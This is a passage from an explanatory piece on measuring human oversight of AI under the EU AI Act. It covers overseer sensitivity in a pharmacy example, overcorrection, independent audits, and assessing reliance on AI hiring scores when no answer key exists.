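Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and higher shares become positive. Suppose a pharmacist rejects 70 per cent of wrong replies and 10 per cent of right ones, and after a course on automation bias rejects 85 and 22 per cent. Sensitivity is about 1.8 both times, so the pharmacist has become more suspicious but no better at telling right replies from wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 replies were wrong, the pharmacist would catch seven or eight more errors after the course and reject about 114 more correct replies.

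An auditor who counted only how many planted errors reviewers caught would call that course a success. Laux and Ruschemeier warn about this kind of overcorrection. They think Article 14 may encourage providers to design systems that push overseers to overcorrect, although the deployer and the people affected by the decisions would bear the consequences. Overcorrection could still be worthwhile if a missed error might kill someone and a needless rejection takes up only five minutes.

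Outside measurement still depends on human judgement. If the senior pharmacist doing the audit can see the AI's reply and the first pharmacist's approval, they could rely on both without noticing. An independent audit would hide both until the senior pharmacist had written their own answer, but this takes longer.

Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on their framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The trial tested whether the template was practical and didn't measure whether layered oversight reduces harm. Langer and colleagues add that testing overseers properly requires expertise many organisations lack, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests when the AI or the staff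 change. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing overseers when its results are unclear.

### When nobody has an answer key

Planted errors and error counts require someone to know the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring, which they take from earlier work by Langer and colleagues. A provider sets a rule that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The AI then selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview:

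0.30 / 0.40 = 75 per cent

This result is unfair by the provider's rule. The employer might judge it fair after looking at the candidates, and a court applying EU discrimination law would consider the context as well as the numbers. If the overseer accepts the AI's shortlist, nobody can say whether that is over-reliance without first deciding what fairness requires. Court judgments are even harder to assess, because only another legal procedure can establish that one is wrong.

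An auditor can still measure reliance in such cases, as researchers did with sepsis doses. The employer could show the AI's score to a random half of its recruiters and compare how often each half shortlists a candidate. The difference would tell the employer how much the score influences its recruiters, but whether that influence is too large remains a question of values.

This comparison describes the recruiters as a group, but a rejected applicant will want to know about one decision. Under Article 26, employers will have to tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is helping them decide, so some applicants will probably ask whether the system changed the result. A recruiter could give a useful answer if they had recorded a view before seeing the score. If they saw the score first, they would have to imagine deciding without it, perhaps months later, when the employer may already have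 deleted the logs.
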